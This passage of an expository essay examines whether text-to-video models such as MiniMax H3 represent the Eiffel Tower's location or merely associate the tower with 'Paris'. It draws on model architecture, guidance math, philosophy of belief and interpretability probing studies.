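# Does a text-to-video model that shows the Eiffel Tower for Paris represent the fact that the tower is in Paris?

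## How a text-to-video model gets from "Paris" to the Eiffel Tower

A text-to-video model generates a short video clip from a written prompt. Given the prompt "a street in Paris", it will usually include the Eiffel Tower, even though the prompt doesn't mention it. A person who drew the scene that way would probably do so because they know where the tower is. It is much less clear what to conclude about the model. It may represent the proposition that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris (call this the location fact), or the word "Paris" may only lead it to produce the tower's shape, with nothing in the system that amounts to a fact about where anything is.

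Researchers and companies already infer what a model knows from the video it generates. *LOVE* (2025), a benchmark for text-to-video models, tests for landmarks such as the Eiffel Tower under the heading "world knowledge". Black Forest Labs, which sells a video model, claims the model can draw on world knowledge for documentaries, according to The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs makes FLUX 3 Video generally available*.

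In the nearest academic study, *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?*, Liu and Zhang (2026) had OpenAI's Sora 2 generate videos of 500 tourist attractions. They got fairly good results from short prompts, which they said suggested "a stable underlying representation of global visual knowledge". But their prompts described each attraction, and they scored each video by comparing it with a photograph of the attraction. This tests whether the model can show what a landmark looks like, but not whether it represents where the landmark is. No published study appears to have tested the latter in a text-to-video model. The closest experiments used language models and image generators, and their results apply to video models only to the extent that the models work in similar ways.

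### From prompt to pixels

MiniMax H3, which the Chinese company MiniMax released in the summer of 2026, is a good example. The company published a description of the model's parts, along with most of its weights, which are the numbers set during training.

Before anything visual happens, a prompt rewriter may go to work. This is a language model that expands the user's prompt into a longer text. Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *WanPE*, describe the rewriter that Alibaba built for its Wan3.0 video model, and they write the whole process as two steps:

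y ~ π(· | x), then v ~ G(· | y)

Here x is the user's prompt, y is the rewritten text, v is the video, π is the rewriter, and G is the rest of the system. The second step does not contain x, so the prompt affects the video only through y. If the rewriter turns "a street in Paris" into "a cobbled street at dusk, the Eiffel Tower in the distance", G's input already mentions the tower, and the video is no evidence that G would have added it otherwise.

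A rewriter might add the Eiffel Tower to a prompt that mentions only Paris. MiniMax says in the model card for H3 that its rewriter "may also supplement missing or underspecified semantic details". One sample of its output, for a scene on a starship, is several hundred words long and specifies the captain's age, the colour of her tunic and a French horn on the soundtrack.

To train Alibaba's rewriter, Zhu and colleagues captioned about 1.05 million real clips, had a language model infer from each caption the short request a user might have typed, and then trained the rewriter to turn the request into the caption. If a caption describes a Paris street with the tower behind it, and the inferred request says only "a street in Paris", training rewards the rewriter for adding the tower. A second round of training penalises it for dropping or contradicting anything in the request but accepts compatible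 additions, so the tower would surely pass. Neither company reports a Paris example, so this is a prediction, but it is easy to check for H3. Documentation from ComfyUI, a program for running image and video models, describes H3's rewriter as a separate step that returns its text to the user, who can search it for the word "Eiffel".

Next, the text encoder turns the text into vectors (lists of numbers). H3 uses an entire pretrained language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, and takes the vectors from its 50th layer. The Decoder's *Lightricks open-sources AI video model LTX-2, challenges Sora and Veo* reports that LTX-2, a January 2026 model from the Israeli company Lightricks, similarly uses the language model Gemma3-12B as its encoder, but combines the output of all its layers. Language models of this kind can answer questions about where the Eiffel Tower is before anyone attaches them to a video model,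 so the vector for "Paris" may already contain information about the tower when it leaves the encoder.

The denoiser then turns random noise into video step by step, guided by those vectors. It works on a compressed version of the clip. In H3, each position that the denoiser handles covers a patch of 32 by 32 pixels over four frames, so a clip 768 pixels high is only 24 positions tall, and a distant tower might take up a column of eight or ten. The text gets its influence through attention. For each position i, the network computes a weight for every element j that it can draw on:

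aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

It then multiplies each of a third set of vectors, vⱼ, by its weight and adds up the results. Learned matrices produce q, k and v from the elements, and d is the number of entries in each q and k vector. H3 runs text and video through attention as one sequence, so a patch above the rooftops can take up information from the vector for "Paris" as well as from the patches around it. For the tower to appear, some patches above the rooftops have to end up showing girders instead of sky by the end of the steps.

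Finally, a decoder expands the compressed video into pixels. It gets no text, so it can sharpen a tower but is unlikely to add one. H3's high-resolution mode is a partial exception, because it runs the finished clip and the original text through the model again.

### What training on captioned clips rewards

Developers train the denoiser on real clips with captions. In the recipe that most recent open models follow, they take a compressed clip z, mix it with random noise ε to a degree t between 0 and 1, and have the network f work out from the mixture and the caption's vectors c which way the noise lies:

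zₜ = (1 − t)·z + t·ε, with error ‖f(zₜ, t, c) − (ε − z)‖²

Training lowers the denoiser's average error over a very large number of clips. A denoiser with the lowest possible error would generate, for any caption, the same mix of clips that appears with that caption in the training data. If six in ten clips captioned "a street in Paris" showed the tower (an invented figure), this ideal denoiser would show it about six times in ten. Guidance, a setting that strengthens the prompt's effect on the output, could raise that share.

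The captions probably skew the data towards the tower. Models now write most of them. Zhu and colleagues used a model that works from a clip's picture and sound, and MiniMax built captioning models that process around 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) for most source material and condense the result to about 4,000. A captioner that has only the footage needs some clue before it can write "Paris", and the Eiffel Tower is the best one. It may well caption a side street in the eleventh arrondissement "a European street". If so, the tower appears more often in clips captioned "Paris" than in views from the streets of Paris. Neither group publishes counts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

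Nothing in the error term refers to geography. If the captions had consistently put the tower in Lyon, the same training would have rewarded the model for showing it in Lyon. But training might still produce more than a link between a word and a shape. The data also include the tower from the river, the tower in old newsreels, and Paris from the air. A network that encoded where the tower is might do better across all of these captions than one that stored each pairing separately. The training objective is compatible with both outcomes, so resolving the dispute requires other evidence.

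### Which current systems allow a test

Video models are replaced quickly. A June 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, which ranks models by blind user votes, had ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 level at the top, followed by versions of Kling 3.0 and Google's Veo 3.1. 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了* reported that Kling 4.0 went into beta testing on 28 September and Vidu Q4 Preview came out on 8 October.

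For the question about Paris, access to a model matters more than its rank. With a closed model, an outsider can only change the prompt and watch the clip. Open weights also let an outsider record the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing one input) and make interventions (deliberate changes to activations or weights that show what depends on them). MiniMax H3 is the most prominent open system. The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model* placed it second in text-to-video at its release. ByteDance did not release the weights of Seedance 2.5, which came out the same day. Lightricks released LTX-2.5 with open weights in September, according to gen-ai.news' *LTX-2.5* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* also lists MAGI-2 Preview, from the Chinese start-up Sand.ai, as open. A laboratory with little hardware might prefer an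 older, smaller model. The *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes an open one with 8.3 billion parameters, about a quarter of the size of H3's denoiser.

Prompt rewriters are now close to standard in text-to-video systems. *HunyuanVideo* (2024) describes one that rephrases the user's prompt to resemble the training captions. Zhu and colleagues define a modern text-to-video system as a rewriter plus a video generator. They name separate rewriters for H3 and LTX-2.5, while Seedance, Kling 3.0 and HappyHorse each build the rewriter into the service that generates the video. When film professionals compared clips from Alibaba's generator, Zhu and colleagues' largest rewriter raised the preference score over the raw prompt by 10.66 to 18.84 points for clips of 5 to 15 seconds, and by 50.86 points for 30-second clips.

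The best-known products therefore provide the weakest evidence. A tower in a Seedance clip could have come from the rewriter, and nobody outside ByteDance can read the rewritten prompt to check. H3 is better suited to a test. MiniMax offers its rewriter only as a closed online service, but an experimenter can leave it out and run the open part of H3 on the original prompt.

### Facts, concepts and associations

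A representation here is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. Philosophers disagree about what else is required. A representation's content is how it represents things as being, and we specify it by stating the conditions under which the representation would be true or accurate.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes the concepts an AI system uses from the propositions it represents. A concept picks out a thing or a kind of thing, such as Paris or the Eiffel Tower. A proposition combines concepts into something true or false. The same active concepts can be consistent with different propositions. In Chalmers' example, a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, a model with an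 active state for the city and another for the tower might be representing that the tower is in Paris, that it is not in Paris, that it is the symbol of Paris, or no proposition at all.

An association is weaker still. It is a learned tendency for one item to bring up another, and it doesn't specify how the two are related. "Salt" brings up "pepper" for most English speakers. That association can be strong or weak, but it can't be true or false, because it is not a claim about salt and pepper. If "Paris" only brings up the tower inside the model, then the model has not represented the tower's location, so it has not got the location right.

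Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from dormant ones. For example, he believes that Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep. He suggests that in a neural network, active attitudes would be in the activations and dormant ones in the weights. So the claim that a video model represents the fact that the tower is in Paris could mean that the fact is stored in its weights, or that it is active while the model generates a particular clip. The second is harder to establish, because a model might store the fact and still produce the tower by a simpler process that doesn't use it.

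### The inference and its rivals

With these terms in hand, the reasoning from the clip to the fact looks like this:

1. Given a prompt that mentions Paris but not the tower, the model usually shows the Eiffel Tower.
2. The best explanation of this is that the model represents the location fact.
3. So the model represents the location fact.

This is an inference to the best explanation, and it is no stronger than its second premise. Anyone with access to a video model can check the first premise, but checking the second requires comparing the explanation with its alternatives, and a clip showing the tower isn't enough for that. The same difficulty affects inferences from a bad video to a lack of knowledge. In *T2VWorldBench*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) scored videos from ten models, mostly below 0.70 on a scale up to 1, and concluded that most of the models fail to understand world knowledge.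 But a model might hold a fact and still render it badly.

At least four explanations of the tower are in play.

- The tower is common in clips captioned "Paris", and the denoiser has picked up that association and nothing more.
- The text encoder, a language model, holds the location fact. The denoiser only draws what the encoder's vectors call for.
- The prompt rewriter added the tower to the text, and the rest of the system carried out the instruction.
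- The denoiser itself holds the location fact, in its own weights.

Nearly everyone will agree that the Eiffel Tower is common in training clips of Paris, including people who think the denoiser represents the fact that the tower is there, since it would have learned the fact from those clips. The first explanation competes with theirs because it claims that the association between Paris and the tower is enough by itself to account for what the model does.

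The second and third explanations also make it unclear what "the model" refers to. If the rewriter supplied the tower, then perhaps a language model represents the fact about its location, and a company sells that language model and a video generator as one product. Whether the premise is true then depends on whether "the model" includes the language model. If the question is what a network can learn about the world from video, a fact that a language model learned from text doesn't answer it.

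The rewriter is the easiest of the four to rule out, because one can switch it off. In November 2026 Sand.ai announced the full MAGI-2, a model with 480 billion parameters whose weights it promised to open, and showed it filling in a 9×9 Sudoku from a picture of the puzzle. According to 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026), Sand.ai says that it had turned prompt enhancement off and that no language model worked out the answer beforehand. This was the company's own demonstration, and it didn't test geography. Still, a similar run with "a street in Paris" would take minutes, and if the tower appeared, the rewriter could not have put it there. The run wouldn't rule out the text encoder, though. Every prompt passes through the encoder before it reaches the denoiser, so telling those two apart takes experiments inside the network.

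## The view that correct videos are enough

Some philosophers would say that a text-to-video model represents the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if its clips are right about the tower across enough prompts. On this view, nobody needs to look inside the network, just as people attribute beliefs to each other without examining anyone's brain. If a friend sketches the Paris skyline with the tower in it, gives directions to it from the Louvre and books a train to Paris to climb it, nobody needs a brain scan to say that she believes the tower is in Paris.

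The usual prompt supports this view, because a user who types "a street in Paris" hasn't asked for a tower. The model adds it by default, and what a model adds by default seems a better guide to what it represents as true than what it draws on request. When people ask for dragons or talking cats, the clip mostly shows what they requested and reveals little about how the model represents the real world.

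The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a strong recent version of this view, which Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Cappelen and Dever argue that chatbots plainly answer questions and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so we are justified in attributing those to chatbots without any evidence about their mechanisms. This argument is harder to apply to video models, because nobody asks them questions and it is much less obvious that producing a clip on request presupposes a belief. Three older accounts of belief are more useful here.

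### Davidson, Dennett and Schwitzgebel

In a 1973 article, Donald Davidson described radical interpretation, in which an interpreter must work out at the same time what the sentences of a speaker of an unknown language mean and what the speaker believes. Chalmers summarises the task as solving for a system's beliefs, desires and meanings, given only the facts about its behaviour. This is difficult because different combinations of belief and meaning can fit the same behaviour. A man who utters a certain word whenever it rains may mean "rain" and be right, or mean "snow" and be wrong every time. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, which is to prefer the interpretation on which the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent.

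An interpreter of a video model would collect prompts and clips and look for the beliefs that make the clips mostly accurate. If the Paris clips were good, those beliefs would surely include that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. But Davidson starts from the sentences that a speaker holds true, and a video model has no obvious way to hold a clip true, since it generates a dragon over Paris as readily as a tram in Lyon. In later work, Davidson also argued that only a creature able to interpret the speech of others can have beliefs. So one can apply his method to a video model, but he would probably have rejected the conclusion that the model believes the tower is in Paris.

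Daniel Dennett sets a weaker requirement in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He holds that a system has beliefs if its behaviour can be reliably predicted by treating it as a rational agent, and that there is no further fact to discover. Taking this "intentional stance" means working out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicting that it will do what serves those wants. People do this when they play chess against a computer and expect it to protect its queen. With a video model, the natural goal to assume is a clip that fits the prompt. We then add the belief that the tower is in Paris and predict what the model will generate.

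Eric Schwitzgebel identifies a belief with a cluster of dispositions. Someone who believes that the tower is in Paris will tend to say so if asked, go to Paris to see it, infer that it is in France, and feel surprised if it turns out to be missing. A believer doesn't need all of these dispositions but has to match the overall profile fairly well. A video model can match only a small part of it. It doesn't travel, and probably nothing surprises it. The model could be excused, as a paralysed person is excused for not going to Paris, but that person still has nearly all the other dispositions. Feelings such as surprise are a particular obstacle for any AI system. Chalmers notes that Schwitzgebel has since offered a modified concept, "belief*", designed to avoid questions about consciousness.

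### Why one clip isn't enough, and what would be

None of these accounts lets us infer a belief from a single clip. A film director who puts the Eiffel Tower outside the window of a Paris hotel room may think the hotel has that view, or she may know that it doesn't and want the audience to recognise the city. The shot is the same either way, and an interpreter in Davidson's position would need to see a lot more of her work to tell which is true.

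Dennett's account leads to the same requirement, because attributing a belief has to improve our predictions. The rule "if the prompt mentions Paris, draw the tower" predicts the clip of the street just as well as the belief that the tower is in Paris, and it is simpler. Attributing the belief is worthwhile only if it also predicts clips that the rule gets wrong. Schwitzgebel treats a belief as a whole profile of dispositions, and one clip displays only one of them.

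Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply a similar demand to language models. They hold that a system with beliefs needs stable dispositions to act as well as internal representations, and they ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough that the best explanation is that they promote goals. They find the evidence suggestive, especially from games, but inconclusive. A video model acts in far fewer ways than a chatbot, so the pattern has to come from variety in the clips. It might look like this:

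- The tower appears when the prompt identifies Paris without naming it, for example as the city where Victor Hugo is buried.
- It doesn't appear in Lyon, or in the Paris of 1850, decades before anyone built it.
- A camera at the top of the tower looks out over the Seine and the roofs of Paris.
- Seen from the Trocadéro, the tower stands across the river. In a narrow courtyard, walls usually hide it.
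- If the prompt stipulates that engineers have moved the tower to Rome, it appears in Rome and disappears from Paris.

If a model did all this reliably, there would be a good case by Dennett's standard that it represents the fact that the tower is in Paris. By Schwitzgebel's standard, the case would be about as strong as it could be for a system that makes only silent videos. Middling scores on world-knowledge benchmarks suggest that the models of 2025 would have managed only part of this.

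How often the tower appears is not a good measure of the belief's strength. Most streets in Paris have no view of the tower, so a model that puts it at the end of every street is less sensitive to its location than a model that often leaves it out. The rate also depends on settings. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that repeated sampling is a poor measure of a language model's confidence, because the user controls parameters that change how consistent the answers are. Similarly, turning up a video model's guidance setting could raise the tower's appearances from six clips in ten to nine without making the model more confident about where the tower is.

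If a model gets only some videos right, the answer doesn't have to be no. A model might keep the tower out of Lyon but put it in Paris in 1850 and in a French village. Chalmers suggests that when an AI system's verdict depends on the prompt, we might treat the case like what Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", where a person has no definite belief but perhaps has one relative to some contexts. That description seems to fit this model too.

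Someone who judges by behaviour can accept that the prompt rewriter or the text encoder supplied the tower, because the whole product still behaves as if the tower is in Paris. But then the belief belongs to the product, which leaves open what the denoiser has learned.

### Representation without a mind

A propositional attitude is a state such as believing or wanting that something is the case. Philosophers usually take these states to be mental, so a dispute about whether a video model believes anything quickly becomes a dispute about whether it has a mind. Chalmers therefore introduces *generalized* propositional attitudes, which play the same role in explanations but don't require a mind. His simplest example is a thermostat, which plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

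Chalmers also doesn't require the roughly sentence-like structure of traditional propositions. It would be surprising if a denoiser contained anything like the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", but he also counts map-like and pictorial states, such as a mouse's internal map of the places around it. We can specify the content of a map by the set of possible worlds in which the map would be accurate. Suppose a video model has a state that works like a rough map, with the tower beside the Seine. If the tower is in Paris in every world where that map is accurate, the state represents the fact that the tower is in Paris.

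This view makes it much easier to answer yes, because the model's lack of speech and probable lack of feelings no longer matter. But a yes also means less, since a system can pass this test without believing or understanding anything in the ordinary sense.

A defender of the behavioural view can adopt Chalmers's concept, but two obstacles remain. First, Chalmers distinguishes states that endorse a content from states that merely suppose it, and he describes the mouse as endorsing its map. A video model often depicts things that aren't true, so the defender would have to explain why its depiction of Paris counts as an endorsement when its depictions of dragons don't. Second, Chalmers relaxes the conditions on attitudes, but he doesn't return to treating behaviour as the only evidence for them. He says that behaviourist programmes such as Davidson's have gradually fallen out of favour, and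 he would interpret a neural network using its weights, activations and history as well as its inputs and outputs. His account therefore doesn't support relying on behaviour alone.

### Video generators as world simulators

AI companies have made much larger claims based on watching clips. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the technical report on the first Sora, called scaling up such models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". The evidence was qualitative. In the generated videos, people and objects moved consistently through three-dimensional space as the camera turned, and objects often persisted after being hidden or leaving the frame. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man who bit a burger left bite marks. The report attributed all this to scale, since nobody had built in assumptions about objects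 or three-dimensional space. It also acknowledged that glass didn't shatter properly, eating didn't always change the food, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), when a basketball player missed a shot, earlier models might teleport the ball into the hoop, but in Sora 2 it rebounds off the backboard. The company said that the model's mistakes often looked like those of an "internal agent" that it was implicitly modelling, and that a useful simulator has to be able to model failure. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Bill Peebles, the head of the Sora team, argued that a language model has to develop an internal representation of how the world works to predict text well, and that the same is true, and "in many ways more explicit", for video.

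That infers what is inside the model from how well it performs, and in the interview Peebles supports the inference by pointing to scale and better clips. The rebound is real evidence that the model doesn't simply draw whatever the prompt asks for. But basketball films show many missed shots bouncing off the backboard, so a model could also have learned the pattern from them without containing anything we would want to call an agent.

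OpenAI itself has since changed direction, closing Sora in the spring of 2026. At the time, *Is The AI Bubble Bursting?* (Rahul M, 2026) cited a report that the research team would continue to work on world simulation for robotics. But by November the company had disbanded its stand-alone robotics team. According to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026), OpenAI said its researchers had begun the year expecting to build robotics on models such as Sora, then found they could apply general-purpose models like GPT-6 Astra directly. This is a judgement about the best route to useful robots, made under pressure to cut costs, and it doesn't show that video models lack an internal model of the world.

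Google DeepMind still claims that its models simulate the world. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presents its latest interactive system as "a new generation of world simulation". The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* quotes the company as saying that simulating the world is a crucial part of building AGI (artificial general intelligence). Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes while the user steers. This would allow a richer behavioural test than a fixed clip, because a tester could turn a corner in a simulated Paris and see whether the tower was still where it should be. But a success would be hard to credit to the video model alone, because Google's Gemini models ground the simulation in real-world appearance, and a language model can plan the steps and check the frames.

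Even if the claim is true, it has limited bearing on whether a model represents the Eiffel Tower's location. Object permanence and the way balls rebound are regularities that hold in every city. The tower's location is a particular fact, and a model could simulate falling objects perfectly without representing which city the tower is in.

### Block's table machine

The best-known objection to judging by behaviour alone is a thought experiment that Ned Block published in 1981. He imagined a machine that contains an enormous table of possible exchanges, finds the one that matches the conversation so far, and prints the stored reply. Its conversation would be as good as a clever person's. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and therefore that intelligent behaviour isn't sufficient for intelligence.

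In a video version, someone writes down every prompt of up to twenty words, films a suitable clip for each, and stores the clips in a machine that plays the matching one when given a prompt. The machine would pass every test in the list above, including the one about Rome. Yet it has no internal state that stands for the tower and is used for more than one clip. Replacing the clip for "a street in Paris" with one without the tower would leave every other clip of Paris unchanged. It seems wrong to say that this machine represents the tower as being in Paris, even though its videos are as good as those of a system that does.

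A behaviourist can accept the conclusion and say that the table does represent the fact that the tower is in Paris. Whoever filled it in knew where the tower was, and the table preserves that knowledge in a form that guides what the machine does. This view is consistent, but it makes it hard to explain how the machine differs from a well-indexed film archive, which few people would say has beliefs.

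A better reply is that no such machine could exist. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words, which is about the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all are nonsense, but even if only one in 10⁴⁰ made sense, the table would need 10⁴⁰ clips, whereas the denoiser of MiniMax H3 has roughly 33 billion weights, or about 3 × 10¹⁰. Any real system that handles such a range of prompts must use a more compact method than looking up the answer. Millière and Buckner make a related point about language models, which memorise some of their training text word for word but have a limited capacity to do so, and demonstrably produce text that was not in the training data.

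This reply is good, but it changes the view by treating correct videos as evidence of something inside the model. Whether the model represents the fact then depends on what is inside it. Millière and Buckner, who distinguish performance from competence, make the general point that success at a task is only defeasible evidence of the ability behind it, because a system can be right for the wrong reasons.

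The argument from size is also weakest for Paris. It rules out a table that covers every prompt, but not a model that generates most scenes flexibly and has something close to a stored answer for a few very common ones. The Eiffel Tower in Paris must be among the most frequently filmed combinations of landmark and city. A model without a table or the location fact might also produce a good part of the same pattern from a large set of learned associations, which takes up far less room than 10⁴⁰ clips.

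## The view that the videos show only an association

Sceptics think that learned associations fully explain why the model shows the Eiffel Tower in clips of Paris. Anyone who says the model also represents the fact that the tower is in Paris has to assume that the network contains something more than these associations, and a clip of a Paris street gives no obvious reason to assume that.

Association can explain several kinds of output. A model leaves the tower out of videos of Lyon because hardly any clips captioned "Lyon" contain it. It puts the tower across the river in views from the Trocadéro because thousands of tourists have filmed it from there. Association can also explain why a model would show the tower for "the city where Victor Hugo is buried", provided the text encoder turns the phrase into vectors close to those for "Paris". A correct response to the prompt in which engineers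 have moved the tower to Rome would be harder to explain, since nobody has footage of Paris after the tower's removal. But there seems to be no published evidence that any video model handles that prompt.

### Typical of Paris and located in Paris

The Eiffel Tower is a poor test case because it is both typical of Paris and located there. A model that has only learned what is typical of Paris will therefore get the tower's location right by luck. Other objects have only one of these properties. Berets are typical of Paris, at least in films, and a model that puts one on a passer-by has learned something about how people picture the city. But it would be odd to say that the model represents the fact that berets are in Paris, since most berets are elsewhere. A small copy of the Statue of Liberty does stand in Paris, on an island in the Seine, but few people would call it typical of the city.

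An association also lacks the direction that a location has. One common measure of how strongly two things go together compares how often they occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

p(tower, Paris) / [p(tower) · p(Paris)]

Suppose the tower is in 30% of clips captioned "Paris" and in 0.1% of all clips (all frequencies in this example are invented). The measure is then 30 / 0.1 = 300. If 0.3% of all clips have "Paris" in the caption, then 90% of the clips with the tower are Paris clips, and the measure is again 90 / 0.3 = 300. Swapping the two items leaves the measure unchanged, but swapping them in "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" makes a true sentence false. The percentages 30 and 90 differ only because Paris clips are more common than tower clips, so they don't indicate whether the tower is in Paris or Paris is in the tower.

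### How guidance turns a tendency into a rule

The usual method of generating clips undermines one objection to this view. The objection is that a model working from frequencies should leave the tower out fairly often, as the training clips do, so a model that shows it nearly every time has perhaps learned something firmer than a frequency.

The method is called classifier-free guidance. During training, developers blank out some of the captions, so that the same denoiser also learns to work without a prompt. During generation, it makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt's vectors c and one with an empty prompt ∅, and the system exaggerates the difference between them:

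f_w = f(zₜ, t, ∅) + w · [f(zₜ, t, c) − f(zₜ, t, ∅)]

When w = 1, this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. A higher w pushes the clip further towards whatever distinguishes that prompt from no prompt. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (2026), which adapts guidance to favour physically plausible videos, cites Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) and Ho and Salimans (2022) for the underlying idea.

In terms of probabilities, guidance aims at roughly this:

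p_w(tower) ∝ p(tower) × [p(tower | Paris) / p(tower)]^w

With the same invented figures and w = 2, clips with the tower get a score of 0.001 × 300² = 90. Clips without it get 0.999 × (0.7 / 0.999)², or about 0.49. The tower's share is 90 / 90.49, so a model that had learned a frequency of three in ten would show the tower about 99% of the time.

Doing the same sum for other things makes it clearer what guidance strengthens:

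| Item (invented figures) | Share of Paris clips | Share of all clips | Share at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 30% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Beret | 3% | 0.1% | 49% |
| Parked car | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Modern office tower | 5% | 10% | 2% |

Guidance favours what is distinctive of Paris, even if it is rare there. Berets go from being rare to appearing in about half the clips. Guidance does not make parked cars more common, although they line the streets of Paris, because they are just as common elsewhere. Office towers nearly disappear, even though the Montparnasse Tower is in Paris just as the Eiffel Tower is.

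Real sampling only approximates the distribution in the formula, because the system applies guidance separately at every noise level and the results don't combine exactly. The formula also assumes that the prompt favours all clips with the tower equally, when it surely favours a postcard view more than a glimpse between chimneys. Still, developers can use guidance settings well above 2. For example, Zhang, Yu and colleagues ran their own video model at 6.0 in *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026).

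None of this shows that the model doesn't represent the fact that the tower is in Paris, because guidance would exaggerate the model's output in the same way if it did. But it does mean that the tower's appearing every time is no evidence against the sceptic.

### Marcus on pixels and objects

In February 2024, the day after OpenAI unveiled the first Sora, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a more sweeping objection in *Sora's Surreal Physics*. He called Sora "a model of how images change over time", not of what things in the world do. In one of the clips that OpenAI chose to publish, a man in a tan shirt walks behind a man in a blue shirt and disappears. In another, wolf pups appear and vanish. Marcus argued that a world model needs, above all, stable representations of lasting things, and that Sora had none. He predicted that more data wouldn't help, because the glitches didn't come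 from the data.

In a follow-up essay, *No, Sora has not "learned physics"*, he compared Sora with a physics engine, a program used in video games. A physics engine keeps a list of objects and their locations, updates the list, and then draws the view. He said Sora had no such list and contained information only about pixels.

Marcus's example most relevant to Paris is a Sora video of a monkey playing chess in a park. He noticed that the board had seven squares on each side and that there were three kings, errors that don't involve physics. Sora had presumably trained on many ordinary chessboards. Each small patch of the image looked right, so he concluded that Sora had learned the visual texture of chessboards but not the rules for what a chessboard can be.

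If Marcus is right, the model can't represent the fact that the tower is in Paris, because a system with no state that stands for the tower as a single lasting thing can't have a state about where that thing is. Its videos of girders above zinc roofs would only reproduce visual texture.

Marcus repeated the argument when a later version of Sora showed similar glitches. OpenAI has closed Sora, so it is no longer much use for settling the matter, but other models now provide much better evidence.

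Marcus has been more right than wrong about how the models behave. In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) had video models start a process, such as pouring water or deflating an air mattress, then hide it from view and reveal it. Google's Veo 3 succeeded 8.7% of the time, and Sora 2 Pro 8.1%. The process often stopped while hidden, although the same models usually kept it going when it stayed in view. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found failures in newer systems too. Gemini Omni Flash sent three balls into a tunnel and ended up with four. Seedance 2.5 correctly rotated a turntable carrying three cups, one with a ball under it, but then lifted the wrong cup.

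His prediction about data looks weaker. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also trained a model on 1.5 million synthetic clips of objects that pass behind screens, hide in containers or collide. In blind comparisons, human raters placed it third of fourteen systems, well ahead of the others that directly continue a given clip. The researchers acknowledge that these systems differ in design as well as training data, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the data. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that data can't help.

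The evidence is strongest against the claim that video models represent only pixels. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, ran simulated clips of rolling, colliding and flying balls through three open video models and trained probes (small regressions that read a property from a model's activations) to recover the balls' physical properties. The probes recovered speed, momentum and the strength of gravity, though gravity was barely recoverable from the compressed clip itself. They worked better on the 1–2% of positions around the ball than on an average over the whole clip. In two of the models, a probe trained on a rolling ball still worked well, after a small recalibration, when a soda can replaced the ball. In all three models, pushing the activations in the direction that a probe had found made some balls roll right that would have rolled left.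 The models therefore seem to have an internal state that stands for an object and what it is doing.

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that probes on three video models' internal states could distinguish physically plausible videos from implausible ones, often more accurately than probes on networks built specifically to represent video. So Marcus was too quick to infer from glitches that video models have no states for objects, because a model can have a state for an object and still fail to keep it consistent on screen.

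What a model is trained to predict may matter, though. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) found object permanence in models that predict the hidden parts of a video in a learned, abstract form, and contrasted these with models that predict pixels. This gives some support to Marcus's worry about pixels. Kneifl and colleagues also warn that decoding a quantity from a model doesn't establish that the model understands physics.

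These findings all concern what happens within a single clip. A ball's speed affects the next frame, so training directly rewards a denoiser for computing it. The tower's location in Paris is a constant fact that links many clips. A model could represent the tower as a solid object that persists when a bus passes in front of it, and still only associate that object with the word "Paris". A sceptic can therefore doubt that the model represents the tower's location without accepting Marcus's claim about objects, and the sceptic's case is stronger without that claim.

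### Stored facts as links between features

This more modest sceptic faces a different difficulty, because the facts stored in a neural network may themselves be associations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how this could work in language models. It begins with features, which are directions in a network's activations that correspond to particular things or properties. Researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It activated for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in different languages. When the researchers increased its activation enough, the model described itself as the bridge.

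Suppose, as an idealisation, that one unit in a layer corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge and that a unit in the layer's output corresponds to being in San Francisco. A single large weight between them then stores the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. Whenever the first unit becomes active, the weight activates the second, and the model "recalls" the fact. In practice, features spread across many units, so the layer transforms one direction into a mixture of others. Beckmann and Queloz give roughly this illustration:

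Golden Gate Bridge → 0.9 × San Francisco + 1.0 × completed in 1937 + 0.8 × designed by Joseph Strauss

They cite intervention experiments suggesting that language models add such information mainly in layers of this kind. These layers are standard in the transformer, the network design used in most current denoisers and language models, so a denoiser could in principle store facts in the same way, though nobody seems to have shown that one does.

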